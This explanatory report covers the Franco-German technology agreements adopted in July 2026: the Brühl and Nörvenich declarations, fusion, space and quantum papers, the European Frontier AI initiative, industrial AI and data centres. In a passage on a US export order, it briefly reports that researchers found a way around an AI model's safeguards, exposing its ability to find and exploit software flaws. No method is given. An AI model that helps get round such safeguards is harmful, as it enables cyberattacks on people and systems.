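# The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 on AI, space, fusion and quantum

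## How France and Germany make joint agreements, and what was adopted on 17 July 2026

The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 are declarations, plans and position papers on artificial intelligence, space, nuclear fusion, quantum technology and military software. The French and German governments adopted or signed them on 17 July at their annual joint cabinet meeting, which Germany hosted near Cologne. Their shared aim is technological sovereignty, the ability to act without depending on foreign suppliers who could withdraw or control a technology.

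The agreements consist of two sets of meeting conclusions and several shorter papers, most of them about one technology each. There is no single treaty and no document titled "technology pact", although the German news agency dpa reported on the agreements the next day under the headline *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026).

### The two meetings

Chancellor Friedrich Merz received President Emmanuel Macron at Bensberg Castle on the evening of 16 July, and the two delegations held a first working session, according to captions in the German government's *Galerie de photos* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The next morning the two leaders flew by helicopter to Nörvenich air base and chaired the Franco-German Defence and Security Council in a hangar. The German defence ministry's press release, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit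 von Deutschland und Frankreich* (BMVg, 2026), lists the other participants as defence ministers Boris Pistorius and Catherine Vautrin and foreign ministers Johann Wadephul and Jean-Noël Barrot. They discussed nuclear deterrence and armaments, and their published conclusions, the Nörvenich declaration, include the pledge on military AI.

Other ministers had a separate programme in Brühl. According to the timetable Augustusburg Palace published in advance, they would meet their counterparts one to one early in the morning, Macron would be officially welcomed at 11 am, and the joint cabinet meeting would follow. That meeting was the 26th Franco-German Ministerial Council, and its conclusions are the Brühl declaration. Merz and Macron spoke to the press afterwards. Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle had met in the same palace in 1962.

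Technology was a secondary topic that day. *France, Germany expand defence partnership as Europe seeks more military autonomy* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, opened with defence and Chinese competition. The German government's summary, *Working together to build a secure Europe* (Bundesregierung, 2026), has three themes (security, the economy and the EU) and covers AI, fusion and satellites under the economy.

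### What the councils are

The Ministerial Council is a joint meeting of the two national cabinets, usually in full. Regular meetings between the governments go back to the Élysée Treaty of 1963. Since January 2003 they have generally been joint cabinet councils, according to the German transport ministry's *Franco-German cooperation*. There were 26 councils in the 23 and a half years to July 2026, slightly more than one a year.

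The newer legal basis is the Treaty of Aachen, which Macron and then chancellor Angela Merkel signed on 22 January 2019 (DW, *What's in the Franco-German Treaty of Aachen?*, 2019). It supplements the 1963 treaty. Article 23 requires the governments to meet at least once a year, alternating between the two countries (Auswärtiges Amt, *Treaty between the Federal Republic of Germany and the French Republic*, English translation). They therefore met in Toulon in August 2025, where the ministers adopted the economic agenda that the Brühl declaration continues, and in Brühl in 2026. The same article requires a multiyear agenda of joint projects. The Commissioners for Franco-German Cooperation monitor that agenda and report to the council.

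Article 4 covers the Defence and Security Council, the "political steering body" for the two countries' mutual defence commitments. It meets "at the highest level on a regular basis", with no set interval. Under the treaty, the two countries "shall establish" this council, but it already existed. SWP, a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, noted that it had been attached to the Ministerial Council since 2003 and recommended separating the two, but they were still attached in July 2026. Merz and Macron then announced a joint defence and security council again in May 2025, which Euronews reported under the headline *Germany and France to set up 'joint defence and security council'* (2025). Franco-German announcements of new bodies therefore need checking against the bodies that already exist.

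Article 21 of the treaty obliges the two countries to intensify their cooperation on digital transformation, "including in artificial intelligence and disruptive innovation", and to set up common funding mechanisms for joint research programmes. Cooperation on AI was therefore a treaty duty seven years before Brühl. The papers of July 2026 give the details for particular technologies.

### The documents

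The full texts of both declarations are public as the conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) and of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026). Only part of the Brühl declaration concerns technology. The rest covers topics such as emissions trading, the EU budget, border controls and youth exchanges.

Four more papers came from the research ministries. The German ministry described them in a press release, which the industry association Silicon Saxony reposted as *BMFTR* (2026). Dorothee Bär, the German minister for research, technology and space, signed all four, with different French colleagues depending on the subject. The broadest paper, the Joint Research Action Plan, does not appear in the Brühl declaration. It reviews joint research since Toulon and sets priorities for new work on AI, fusion and batteries.

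Accounts of the AI safety agreement differ slightly on its form. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes a deal "signed" at the Ministerial Council, under which the French and German AI safety institutes (public bodies that evaluate the risks of advanced AI) will cooperate with the two countries' ministries. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) describes an official joint statement released that afternoon, and LawAI, a legal research institute, also refers to a joint statement with France. Both descriptions can be correct, since ministers can sign a joint statement.

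The last group consists of non-papers, which are informal position papers that governments circulate to influence a negotiation without being held to every line. The Brühl declaration refers to four joint non-papers on space. One is on IRIS², the EU's planned secure satellite network, and the other three are on radio frequencies.

| Document | Who adopted or signed it | Where to find its content |
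|---|---|---|
| Brühl declaration | The two cabinets, under Merz and Macron | Full text |
| Nörvenich declaration | Merz, Macron, and the foreign and defence ministers | Full text |
| Joint Research Action Plan | Bär; Philippe Baptiste, French research minister | German research ministry's summary |
| Joint Declaration of Intent on Fusion Research | Bär; Baptiste | German research ministry's summary; short passage in the Brühl declaration |
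| Roadmap on breakthrough innovations | Bär; Roland Lescure, French economy minister | German research ministry's summary; short passage in the Brühl declaration |
| Position paper on the EU Quantum Act, a planned EU law | Bär; Baptiste; Anne Le Hénanff, French minister for AI and digital affairs | German research ministry's summary; short passage in the Brühl declaration |
| Agreement on AI safety | The two governments; press summaries name no individual signatories | Joint statement of 17 July; short passage in the Brühl declaration |
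| Four non-papers on space | Joint Franco-German papers; the Brühl declaration names no signatories | Titles and main positions in the Brühl declaration |

### What force the texts have

A text binds states under international law if they intended it to, whatever its title. The Treaty of Aachen has the usual marks of that intention. It uses "shall" for the two countries' commitments, it enters into force only once each country has told the other that it has met its national requirements, and its German and French versions are equally authentic.

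The July declarations have none of these marks. The governments write that they "will" do things, and no clause covers ratification or entry into force. The language versions also differ in status. The German versions, the Deutsch-Französischer Ministerrat's *Schlussfolgerungen des 26. Deutsch-Französischen Ministerrats* (2026) and the Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat's *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), are headed "courtesy translation". The declarations are political commitments, so a government that drops one loses credibility with its partner but cannot be taken to court over it.

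For fusion, the ministers chose a declaration of intent, which is a signed statement of what governments mean to do, normally without legal force or a budget. In March 2026 the two research ministries behind the fusion declaration and their Polish counterpart signed a similar text, the Weimar Triangle's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026). Under its last clause, it "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations". Any of the three can end its cooperation at any time, but should give the others six months' written notice. The fusion declaration very probably has the same standing, since it has the same kind of title and comes from the same ministries.

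Because the texts have no legal force, the wording of each promise matters more, especially the verb. Under the Nörvenich declaration, "France and Germany will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone", a possible military system for data, AI and cloud services. The governments could keep that promise by commissioning a study and then deciding to build nothing. The declaration also promises a regular dialogue between the two countries' top armaments officials, which "will be established and hosted alternately by France and Germany". Anyone can check whether this second promise is kept, because it requires the officials to meet in each country in turn.

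"Explore" works much like "examine". The governments will "actively explore" links between IRIS² and Germany's future national satellites, which obliges them only to look into such links. "Agree" often describes an act that is complete once the text is published. When the two governments agree on four principles for IRIS², they have settled a common position, but the network is an EU programme, so the other member states and the European Commission also have a say.

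"Establish" is the strongest of these verbs, but its strength depends a lot on what is being established. In the passage on fusion, the two countries "are establishing a framework for enhanced cooperation", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do that. Bodies that ministers create can also lapse. According to SWP, several of the bodies below the Defence and Security Council had in practice stopped operating, including its working group on armaments. The armaments dialogue of July 2026 is partly a new attempt at something the two countries had before.

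Where a government summary differs from a declaration, the declaration is the more reliable source. Press releases tend to describe bolder plans than the declarations contain. On the Main Ground Combat System, the long-planned joint tank project, the German defence ministry (BMVg) announced that the two countries will "develop" a technology for networked combat. Under the declaration, they will "investigate an approach" in a research programme and take it as far as a proof of concept. For the AI data platform, the ministry did keep the cautious verb "prüfen" (to examine). The German government's English summary also wrongly expands the "IRIS" in IRIS² as "Infra Red Imaging System".

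OSW's *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies, argues that the Nörvenich declaration was meant to signal continuity even if the far-right National Rally wins the French presidency in 2027, but that it contains few commitments that would bind a new president. That seems right as a description of the text, but political commitments of this kind can still produce results. The Toulon council of 2025 set up a task force on breakthrough innovation on no firmer legal footing. The task force presented its findings in June 2026, and the roadmap that Bär and Lescure signed in July followed from them. Holding the councils every year helps, because ministers need something to report at the next one.

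### Money

Neither declaration contains a sum for any technology commitment. The Brühl declaration contains no euro figures, and the only one in the Nörvenich declaration is the €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine. The German research ministry's account of the four papers that Bär signed and the press summaries of the AI safety agreement contain no figures either.

Any money the two countries spend on these technologies comes through other channels. One is the Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). EU law normally restricts the subsidies a member state may pay to companies, but the IPCEI procedure makes an exception for large joint projects. Several member states put a project together, the European Commission approves it, and each state pays its own companies from its own budget. In the Brühl declaration, the two governments mention this procedure for industrial AI, semiconductors,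 and nuclear and fusion technologies.

In fusion, for example, the joint declaration is separate from the national budget. Two months before Brühl, the German government joined an IPCEI on innovative nuclear technologies. *Germany promotes fusion technology* (2026), an article on the government-backed site deutschland.de, puts the funding at around €2.4 billion in the current legislative period. Germany decided on this funding itself, not through the July fusion declaration, so the sum isn't part of the value of the Franco-German agreements.

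### Sovereignty with open markets

In the Brühl declaration, the two governments call quantum technologies "key for technological sovereignty" without defining technological sovereignty. They do define a narrower term, digital sovereignty, as strengthening "Europe's capacity to act independently while preserving open markets", along with innovation, competitiveness and cooperation with trusted international partners. They had already published a common definition of digital sovereignty in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique*.

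So the governments are not proposing that Europe make everything itself. But the two halves of the definition can conflict, and the declaration has neither a rule for resolving such conflicts nor a list of trusted partners. An official could use the same sentence to justify buying an American cloud service, because it mentions open markets and trusted partners, or choosing a European supplier, because it mentions independent action. A few lines later, the governments say they want to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers" and also to keep partnering with the leading nations in AI. They will have to be more specific in the negotiations on the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package, for which they wrote the definition as part of a joint position.

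## From Toulon to Brühl, August 2025 to June 2026

Much of what the two governments adopted in July 2026 began at the Toulon council of 29 August 2025, Merz's first as chancellor. Merz said afterwards, "The Franco-German engine has started up again" (German Federal Government, *Together for freedom, security and prosperity*, 2025). Before the meeting, Paul Maurice, who runs the Franco-German committee at the French institute Ifri, had argued that the ministers had to adopt clear and concrete roadmaps (Maurice, 2025).

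American pressure was already part of the discussion. That week President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs, or export restrictions on American chips and technology, against countries that regulate and tax digital services. Merz replied that "we are not going to accept threats", and Macron conceded that "we are dependent when it comes to cloud technologies", according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. They agreed on this more easily than on arms. They kept tense subjects, including the joint fighter aircraft, off the agenda, according to The Irish Times' *Merz and Macron anxious to speak the same political language* (2025).

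### What the ministers promised in Toulon

The economic agenda (*Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda*, German Federal Government, 2025) lists 27 flagship projects, ten of which concern chips, AI, quantum computing, space, innovation and digital sovereignty.

On AI, the governments wanted a leading role in the planned IPCEI and closer cooperation on supercomputing. They also announced an initiative to develop joint foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. In quantum computing, they planned to bring together companies and researchers from both countries, with an emphasis on software and industrial uses. For space, they planned a task force to prepare a joint roadmap. For breakthrough innovation, a group of experts would advise France on a new national initiative, while the French public investment bank Bpifrance and SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency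 for Breakthrough Innovation, prepared joint calls for projects. A footnote to the technology chapter makes any new measure that costs money subject to available funds.

The German and French research ministries, BMFTR and MESR, had a separate roadmap with three annexes. According to the first, *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures*, two joint calls in 2020 and 2022 funded 29 AI projects with about €25 million, an average of less than €1 million each. The new plans were larger, and the ministries would look for ways to couple Europe's first exascale supercomputers (capable of a billion billion calculations per second), JUPITER in Jülich and Alice Recoque in France, into a "virtual AI gigafactory". They also planned to develop a memorandum on fusion research by the end of 2025 and prepare concrete cooperation on disruptive innovation by spring 2026.

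### What had become of the promises by July 2026

In Brühl the two cabinets welcomed "significant progress" on the economic agenda and said they would continue the current flagship projects. They did not go through the 27 projects one by one, so readers have to compare the texts to find out what happened to a particular promise.

Some results came before the council and were not part of its declaration. At VivaTech on 17 June 2026, the two digital ministers launched the Forum for the Future, a networking platform for companies, researchers and officials that they had promised in Toulon, according to the German digital ministry's web page *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (BMDS, 2026). The next day, the AI research institutes DFKI in Germany and Inria in France signed an agreement on a joint centre, which DFKI said they would set up in stages from July.

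| Promise in Toulon | Status | Position on 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025 | Done | Took place in Berlin on the planned date |
| Common definition of digital sovereignty | Done | The governments published one in June 2026 |
| Forum for the Future | Done | Ministers launched it in June 2026, according to BMDS |
| Expert advice on a French innovation initiative | Done | A task force reported in June 2026; ministers signed a follow-up roadmap |
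| Fusion memorandum by the end of 2025 | Late | Ministers signed a declaration of intent, apparently in its place |
| Joint work on the AI IPCEI | Continued | The governments "will drive the implementation" |
| Joint space roadmap and task force | Changed | A working group and four non-papers; the declaration contains no roadmap |
| A joint quantum computing ecosystem | Changed | A general commitment to cooperate and a position paper on EU law |
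| Joint foundation models | Changed | Not in the declaration, though the European Frontier AI initiative covers similar ground |
| "Virtual AI gigafactory" | Not mentioned | |
| Wider use of the two states' own office software in public administration | Not mentioned | |

Projects missing from the declaration may still continue, since the cabinets promised in general terms to carry on. But the promises they kept were mostly ones that officials could meet by holding an event or publishing a text. The declaration does not mention coupling two supercomputers, which takes engineers and money. Maurice (2026), in *France-Allemagne*, a memo that Ifri published two days before Brühl, similarly concluded of the whole restart that the governments had only partly put the ambitions of Toulon into practice.

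### The Berlin summit of November 2025

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty on 18 November was the first large follow-up to Toulon. France and Germany brought together 23 other digital ministers, the European Commission and the EU Council presidency (heise online, *Sovereignty Summit*). Macron called the wish for European technology "a refusal of being a vassal" (AFP, *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*, 2025).

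The two governments had two aims there. They wanted Europe to build more of its own technology, and on the same day they announced a partnership with the software companies Mistral AI and SAP on AI for public administration. They also wanted lighter rules, and Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin agree to call for targeted adjustments* describes their joint call for changes to EU digital legislation. Lighter rules help American companies operating in Europe as well as European start-ups, so they do little by themselves to reduce dependence.

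The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) defines digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its members to act autonomously and to "freely choose their own solutions". It rejects isolation and protectionism, and mentions the benefits of working with global partners "when possible". In their own definition of June 2026, France and Germany left out "when possible" and added the preservation of open markets. If anything, the wording had become friendlier to foreign suppliers by the time Washington gave Europe a reason to be more wary of them.

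Work below the level of leaders continued through the spring. In April, the organisers of a Franco-German dialogue among executives handed over a report on industrial AI, according to Fraunhofer (2026). CEA's *French and German partners strengthen cooperation on quantum technologies* (2026) describes a quantum declaration that research and industry organisations agreed on in May.

Relations between the governments worsened over the same months, shortly before their largest bilateral programme failed. They disagreed over the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and over the use of frozen Russian assets. According to Maurice, each side increasingly judged joint projects by their immediate benefits and short-term political drawbacks, and German officials had become wary of large bilateral programmes, which they often saw as slow, complex and politically risky.

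### The end of the joint fighter

Macron and Merkel had launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017. Its central element was the New Generation Fighter, a piloted aircraft that would fly with drones and exchange data with them through a "combat cloud", a secure network linking all the aircraft.

Dassault Aviation of France and Airbus Defence and Space could not agree on how to divide the work on the joint fighter, how to handle intellectual property or which company would be in charge. The governments tried for months to mediate, then abandoned the aircraft in June 2026.

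Maurice sees a disagreement about the purpose of cooperation behind the companies' quarrel. France treated the fighter as an extension of its own strategic autonomy and industrial sovereignty, while Germany wanted more integrated management and shared responsibility. The technology agreements have the same problem, since both governments can sign a text about European sovereignty but expect different things from it.

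At the opening of the ILA air show in Berlin on 10 June, Merz called the failure the end of "a long-standing blockage" and announced that the defence ministers would present a "comprehensive and modern road map" for defence-industrial cooperation at the July council (Wall, 2026, *German Chancellor Teases Defense Work With France After FCAS Split*). The road map would contain "a small number of genuinely relevant and executable projects", with stronger governance. At the same show, the head of the German air force, Holger Neumann, said Germany would probably look for partners for a new fighter.

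The combat cloud survived in a reduced form. In the Nörvenich declaration, the governments undertake to define a "European collaborative combat standard", with shared interfaces and an open, modular architecture, so that all European fighters and drones can work together. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes this as an attempt to save the digital part of FCAS. The goal is more modest than a joint aircraft and probably easier to reach, because France and Germany can each build or buy a different fighter as long as it follows the standard, and no company has to accept a rival as the lead contractor. The two countries still have to agree on the interfaces, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in whose design becomes the standard.

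### The American order of 12 June

Two days after Merz's speech, the US Commerce Department sent an export control order to Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. The order concerned the company's two most advanced models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

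Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing public reporting, attributes the order to cybersecurity concerns, after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This reportedly gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The law firm considers the legal basis new because the department had published three opinions since 2009 in which it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

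It lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the change did little for European customers. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide.

The order was therefore not aimed at Europe, and it was brief, but this hardly mattered to the argument about sovereignty. Washington had put allies under the same restriction as rivals, and European customers had lost a service overnight because of a decision their governments had no part in.

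French and German ministers made this argument at VivaTech, which opened on 17 June, five days after the order, with Germany as the guest country. Trump was in France at the time for the G7 summit at Évian. The two countries' economy and digital ministers opened the fair with a joint call to action and expressed concern about Europe's reliance on technologies under American control, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026). In response, they wanted to start building European sovereignty immediately, as Davies (2026) reports in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*.

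Most of what the ministers presented was older than the order. In Toulon ten months earlier, they had planned Germany's role at VivaTech, the Forum for the Future and a common definition of digital sovereignty. The order added a vivid example and a reason to hurry.

It also showed how little Europe had to fall back on. Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) noted that alternatives to American AI remained scarce. Semafor reported that a French intelligence agency had replaced the American software company Palantir with a domestic rival, but cited a recent analysis warning that European tools are inferior and that buying only European would leave the continent behind in military and cybersecurity applications. A government that accepts both points would want a European fallback and continued access to American models, which is roughly what the Brühl declaration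 sets out.

### Whether the new declarations covered for the failure

Sceptics saw the July meetings as a display of unity after an embarrassing month. *Le Monde* headlined its preview *France and Germany seek to showcase military cooperation after FCAS collapse*. In it, Maurice called the German approach "Germany First", meaning that Berlin decides for itself how to defend the country and makes agreements with Paris or Washington as its interests require. There was also a deadline, since July's Franco-German council was Macron's last before the presidential election of spring 2027.

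The governments answered that they had learned from the fighter project. In Brühl Merz described the new defence plan as "concrete, realistic and targeted". The two governments could point to their June agreement on equal rights as future shareholders in KNDS, the Franco-German tank manufacturer. That agreement settles the question of control before the next big project begins. The new dialogue between the top armaments officials serves the same purpose.

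Merz had promised a small number of executable projects, and the Nörvenich declaration only partly fits that description. It has eight headings for industrial and military cooperation, from tanks to missile defence, and under several of them the governments commit only to explore, examine or assess something.

The charge of a cover-up is weaker for the civilian papers. The work on fusion, space and breakthrough innovation goes back to Toulon, when the fighter project was still under way, and the governments would have had these results to present anyway. The fighter's failure probably made them more prominent. Maurice sees good reasons to shift effort towards AI, quantum technology, chips and space, because they are less exposed to political and industrial deadlock than large arms programmes and cooperation on them can produce results sooner.

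But Maurice also warned that ambitious announcements without solid means of carrying them out tend to increase frustration. The memo recommends giving each priority project to a pair of ministers, one from each country, with a timetable, interim milestones and indicators of progress. The Brühl declaration's passages on AI, space, fusion and quantum technology include no such arrangement. The only result they give a date for is a third EU country joining the European Frontier AI initiative, which the governments expected before the end of the summer.

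## Commitments on frontier AI, industrial AI and data centres

Apart from the agreement on AI safety, the Brühl declaration sets out its civilian AI commitments in two short passages. One lists joint research under the heading of innovation, and the other covers digital sovereignty, AI and data centres. Neither names a responsible ministry or a budget, and the only deadline is for a third country to join the European Frontier AI initiative. But most of the projects are older than the declaration, and the ministries, institutes and companies behind them had already published their own aims and dates.

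### The European Frontier AI initiative

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The initiative centres on a planned non-profit research laboratory with public and private funding. It would give researchers in Europe computing power they would otherwise have to seek at a large American or Chinese company.

The European Commission set out the idea for the Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI Strategy, and France and Germany took it up at the Berlin summit in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* traces the initiative to that strategy, and an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), also credits the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, describes a project announced that month and driven by France, Germany and the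 Commission together.

The planners first wanted to launch in late March 2026. By January they had the support of 30 leading researchers, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi obtained. A few weeks later, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) listed the likely research priorities: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), physical AI (such as robots) and world models (which predict how an environment will change). The planners had not yet decided on the funding, location or leadership.

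In July the two governments wrote that the initiative "has created important momentum" and that they would build on it with "world-class compute, talent, research and investment". These phrases commit them to very little. In the same passage they made two statements that are easier to check. They said they would structure the entities that would carry the initiative forward "in the very short term", and that they expected the third member state before the end of the summer.

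The official launch was on 2 December 2026 at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, about eight months after the original date. According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission. The name had changed to European Future AI Initiative. The initials, the leading countries and the non-profit design are the same, so this is almost certainly the project in the Brühl declaration.

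The governments therefore got five additional countries instead of the one they had expected. It is unclear whether any of the five had joined by the end of the summer. The founders want the legal entity to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a form under EU law that lets three or more member states run a digital project together. This minimum probably explains why the declaration mentioned a third member. In December, four and a half months after the declaration referred to "the very short term", the EDIC still needed approval, and the Commission promised to speed this up. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

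The founders put the initial funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, so most of the initial funding appears to be private. The two partners the Élysée names are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. A year's allocation would provide roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H100-class chips used at 40% of their peak speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The laboratory could therefore train a model well above that threshold. But one very large model could use up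 much of a year's hours, and a research laboratory needs most of its computing power for experiments.

The founders do not seem to want a direct competitor to the leading chatbots. A heading in the press release reads "Beyond Large Language Models", and the stated purpose is research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing power and engineering for universities. The results would be open science, and new companies would turn them into products. This is a reasonable use of a billion euros, but it means the laboratory would have no replacement ready, at least for some years, if Washington again cut off access to an American model, as it did for 18 days in June.

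The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, supported the plan before the launch. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a non-profit is free to try new research methods because it has no commercial pressure to "release or perish". Its conditions for success include a narrow mission, strong security, a leader with both technical and political skill, and governance that does not depend on consensus. The conditions on security and governance look difficult to meet after December. A consortium of seven states tends towards consensus, and CFG wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive work that needs careful oversight, which is hard to combine with a commitment to open science. The founders will have to decide which results, if any, to withhold.

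### Joint research

The declaration mentions "binational AI research with DFKI and INRIA", the German and French research institutes that signed an agreement on a joint centre in June. The governments commit to "deepen and expand" this work to other EU countries. The declaration does not mention the centre or any funding for it.

DFKI spokesman Andreas Schepers told DW that the institutes would set up offices in both countries from July and begin operations by the fourth quarter (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). On that timetable, the centre should have been operating by December 2026, but it is unclear whether it was. The institutes are responsible for the centre, and the governments mainly provide political support.

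The two research ministries, BMFTR and MESR, are responsible for the AI part of the Joint Research Action Plan, which follows their AI annex from Toulon. In that annex, they promised work in four areas. Some promises were small, such as a joint website, regular events and a collection of success stories. The ministries also wanted to strengthen exchange programmes for students and researchers and deepen cooperation between the two countries' supercomputing centres.

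The most ambitious promise was for "strategic projects", large joint efforts in fields where the two countries might compete with the United States and China. The ministries suggested AI models for particular subjects, AI for scientific discovery, cybersecurity, AI chips, and applications in manufacturing and health. In 2025 they committed only to a process for choosing among these fields. The July 2026 action plan is the natural place to make that choice, and the next step would be a funded joint call for proposals. The 2020 and 2022 calls were far too small to pay for a frontier model, but they were enough to get research groups working together.

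### Industrial AI

The declaration comes closest to a plan on industrial AI. The two governments promise to advance the "implementation" of the IPCEI on AI and to identify model applications in important industries, such as carmaking, that the rest of Europe could copy. They also want small and medium-sized companies to adopt AI faster. The reasoning is that Europe's strong manufacturers have a lot of data and can gain from AI even if someone else makes the underlying model.

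The declaration gives no date for the Commission's approval or for the national funding. The word "implementation" also suggests a more finished project than existed a few months earlier. In April 2026 the organisers of the Franco-German AI executives' dialogue still hoped their proposals would help define the IPCEI, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue* (2026).

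That dialogue began in Berlin in January 2025 at the French embassy's initiative. The research organisations Inria, Fraunhofer and IMT (a group of French engineering schools) ran it. More than 100 people from business and research took part in workshops. On 17 April, the organisers handed the final report to senior officials of the two economy ministries.

The report covers two general areas of action, computing infrastructure and regulation, and five sectors: healthcare, manufacturing, media, energy, and food and farming. It suggests using specialised language models to help optimise the energy system, and calls for support schemes to lower technical costs for smaller manufacturers. It also recommends clearer EU rules on AI and data, and extending the cloud cybersecurity label to data spaces, the shared systems in which companies exchange data.

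Officials could turn several of these ideas into IPCEI projects, but the report's advice does not bind either government, and the declaration does not mention the report. Manufacturing is the industry in the report that best fits the governments' later emphasis on cars.

In December, eight European groups, including Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW, pledged to work together on AI projects that may yield up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). That figure is an estimate of what the projects might one day be worth, not an amount the companies have agreed to invest. The pledge involves German and French companies and is close to what the Brühl declaration asks for in industrial AI, but it was announced at a Franco-Dutch government meeting and should not be counted as a result of Brühl. President Emmanuel Macron made the announcement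 with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

### Mistral and SAP in public administration

The partnership that France and Germany announced with Mistral AI and SAP in November 2025 had a firmer timetable than anything on AI in the Brühl declaration. Mistral is the best-known European developer of language models and is also involved in Arcadia, the French military software. SAP is Germany's largest software company. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release, the four parties would sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing by mid-2026. Public authorities would then deploy selected applications between 2026 and 2030.

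The plan has four parts. The first would build AI into enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, SAP's main type of product, which organisations use to manage budgets, purchasing and staff. The second would automate financial work such as sorting invoices and checking accounts. The third consists of AI agents, some to help civil servants draft texts and justify budgets, and others to help citizens find out what they are entitled to and fill in forms. The fourth covers training and joint laboratories. A board under the responsible ministers of both countries would oversee the plan, and other European suppliers could join later.

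The mid-2026 deadline had passed when the cabinets met in Brühl, and their declaration does not mention Mistral, SAP or the framework agreement. A signed contract would have been an obvious success to report, especially in a passage on digital sovereignty, but the omission does not prove that the parties missed the deadline. It remains unclear whether they had signed by December. Until they sign, the 2025 press release is a statement of intent, and the board it describes has no budget to oversee.

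France has meanwhile gone ahead with Mistral on its own. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised every French civil servant a conversational assistant from Mistral, according to ICTbusiness' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push*. A national purchase is simpler than a joint platform because one government does not have to agree with another on financing and control.

### Data centres

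The governments call data centre capacity "a prerequisite for Europe’s AI ambitions, digital sovereignty and competitiveness". They will cooperate by "promoting favourable framework conditions" for investment, connection to the energy system, the use of waste heat and cross-border projects. They will also share their experience with planning and permits. The passage contains no capacity target, site, date or responsible body, so the governments could honour it with a few meetings between officials.

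Europe has larger problems than slow permit procedures, which can delay a data centre by years. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, Associated Press, 2026). European companies also do not make many of the components. In the same declaration, France and Germany promised separate work on electricity markets, which could do more for data centres than the passage about them if it lowers prices.

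The EU runs the large-scale plan for computing power. On 30 July, 13 days after Brühl, the Commission invited companies to bid for seven AI gigafactories with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It offered €10 billion in public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's network of 19 AI data centres. The research laboratory's 100 million GPU hours a year would be about a ninth of what one gigafactory could supply.

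Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed in July, and that the chips would still be American. The Commission hoped to raise the rest.

Anke Hassel and Frieder Kitsch criticised this way of thinking after the Berlin summit. In *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2025), they argue that the governments mistook sovereignty for capacity, meaning how much infrastructure Europe can build, when control matters more. The criticism fits the Brühl passage well. A data centre in France or Germany adds to European capacity whoever owns it, but if an American company runs it, a decision in Washington could still affect the service. The passage does not distinguish between American-run and European-run data centres, and its emphasis on attracting investment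 suggests that the governments would welcome both.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package and European suppliers

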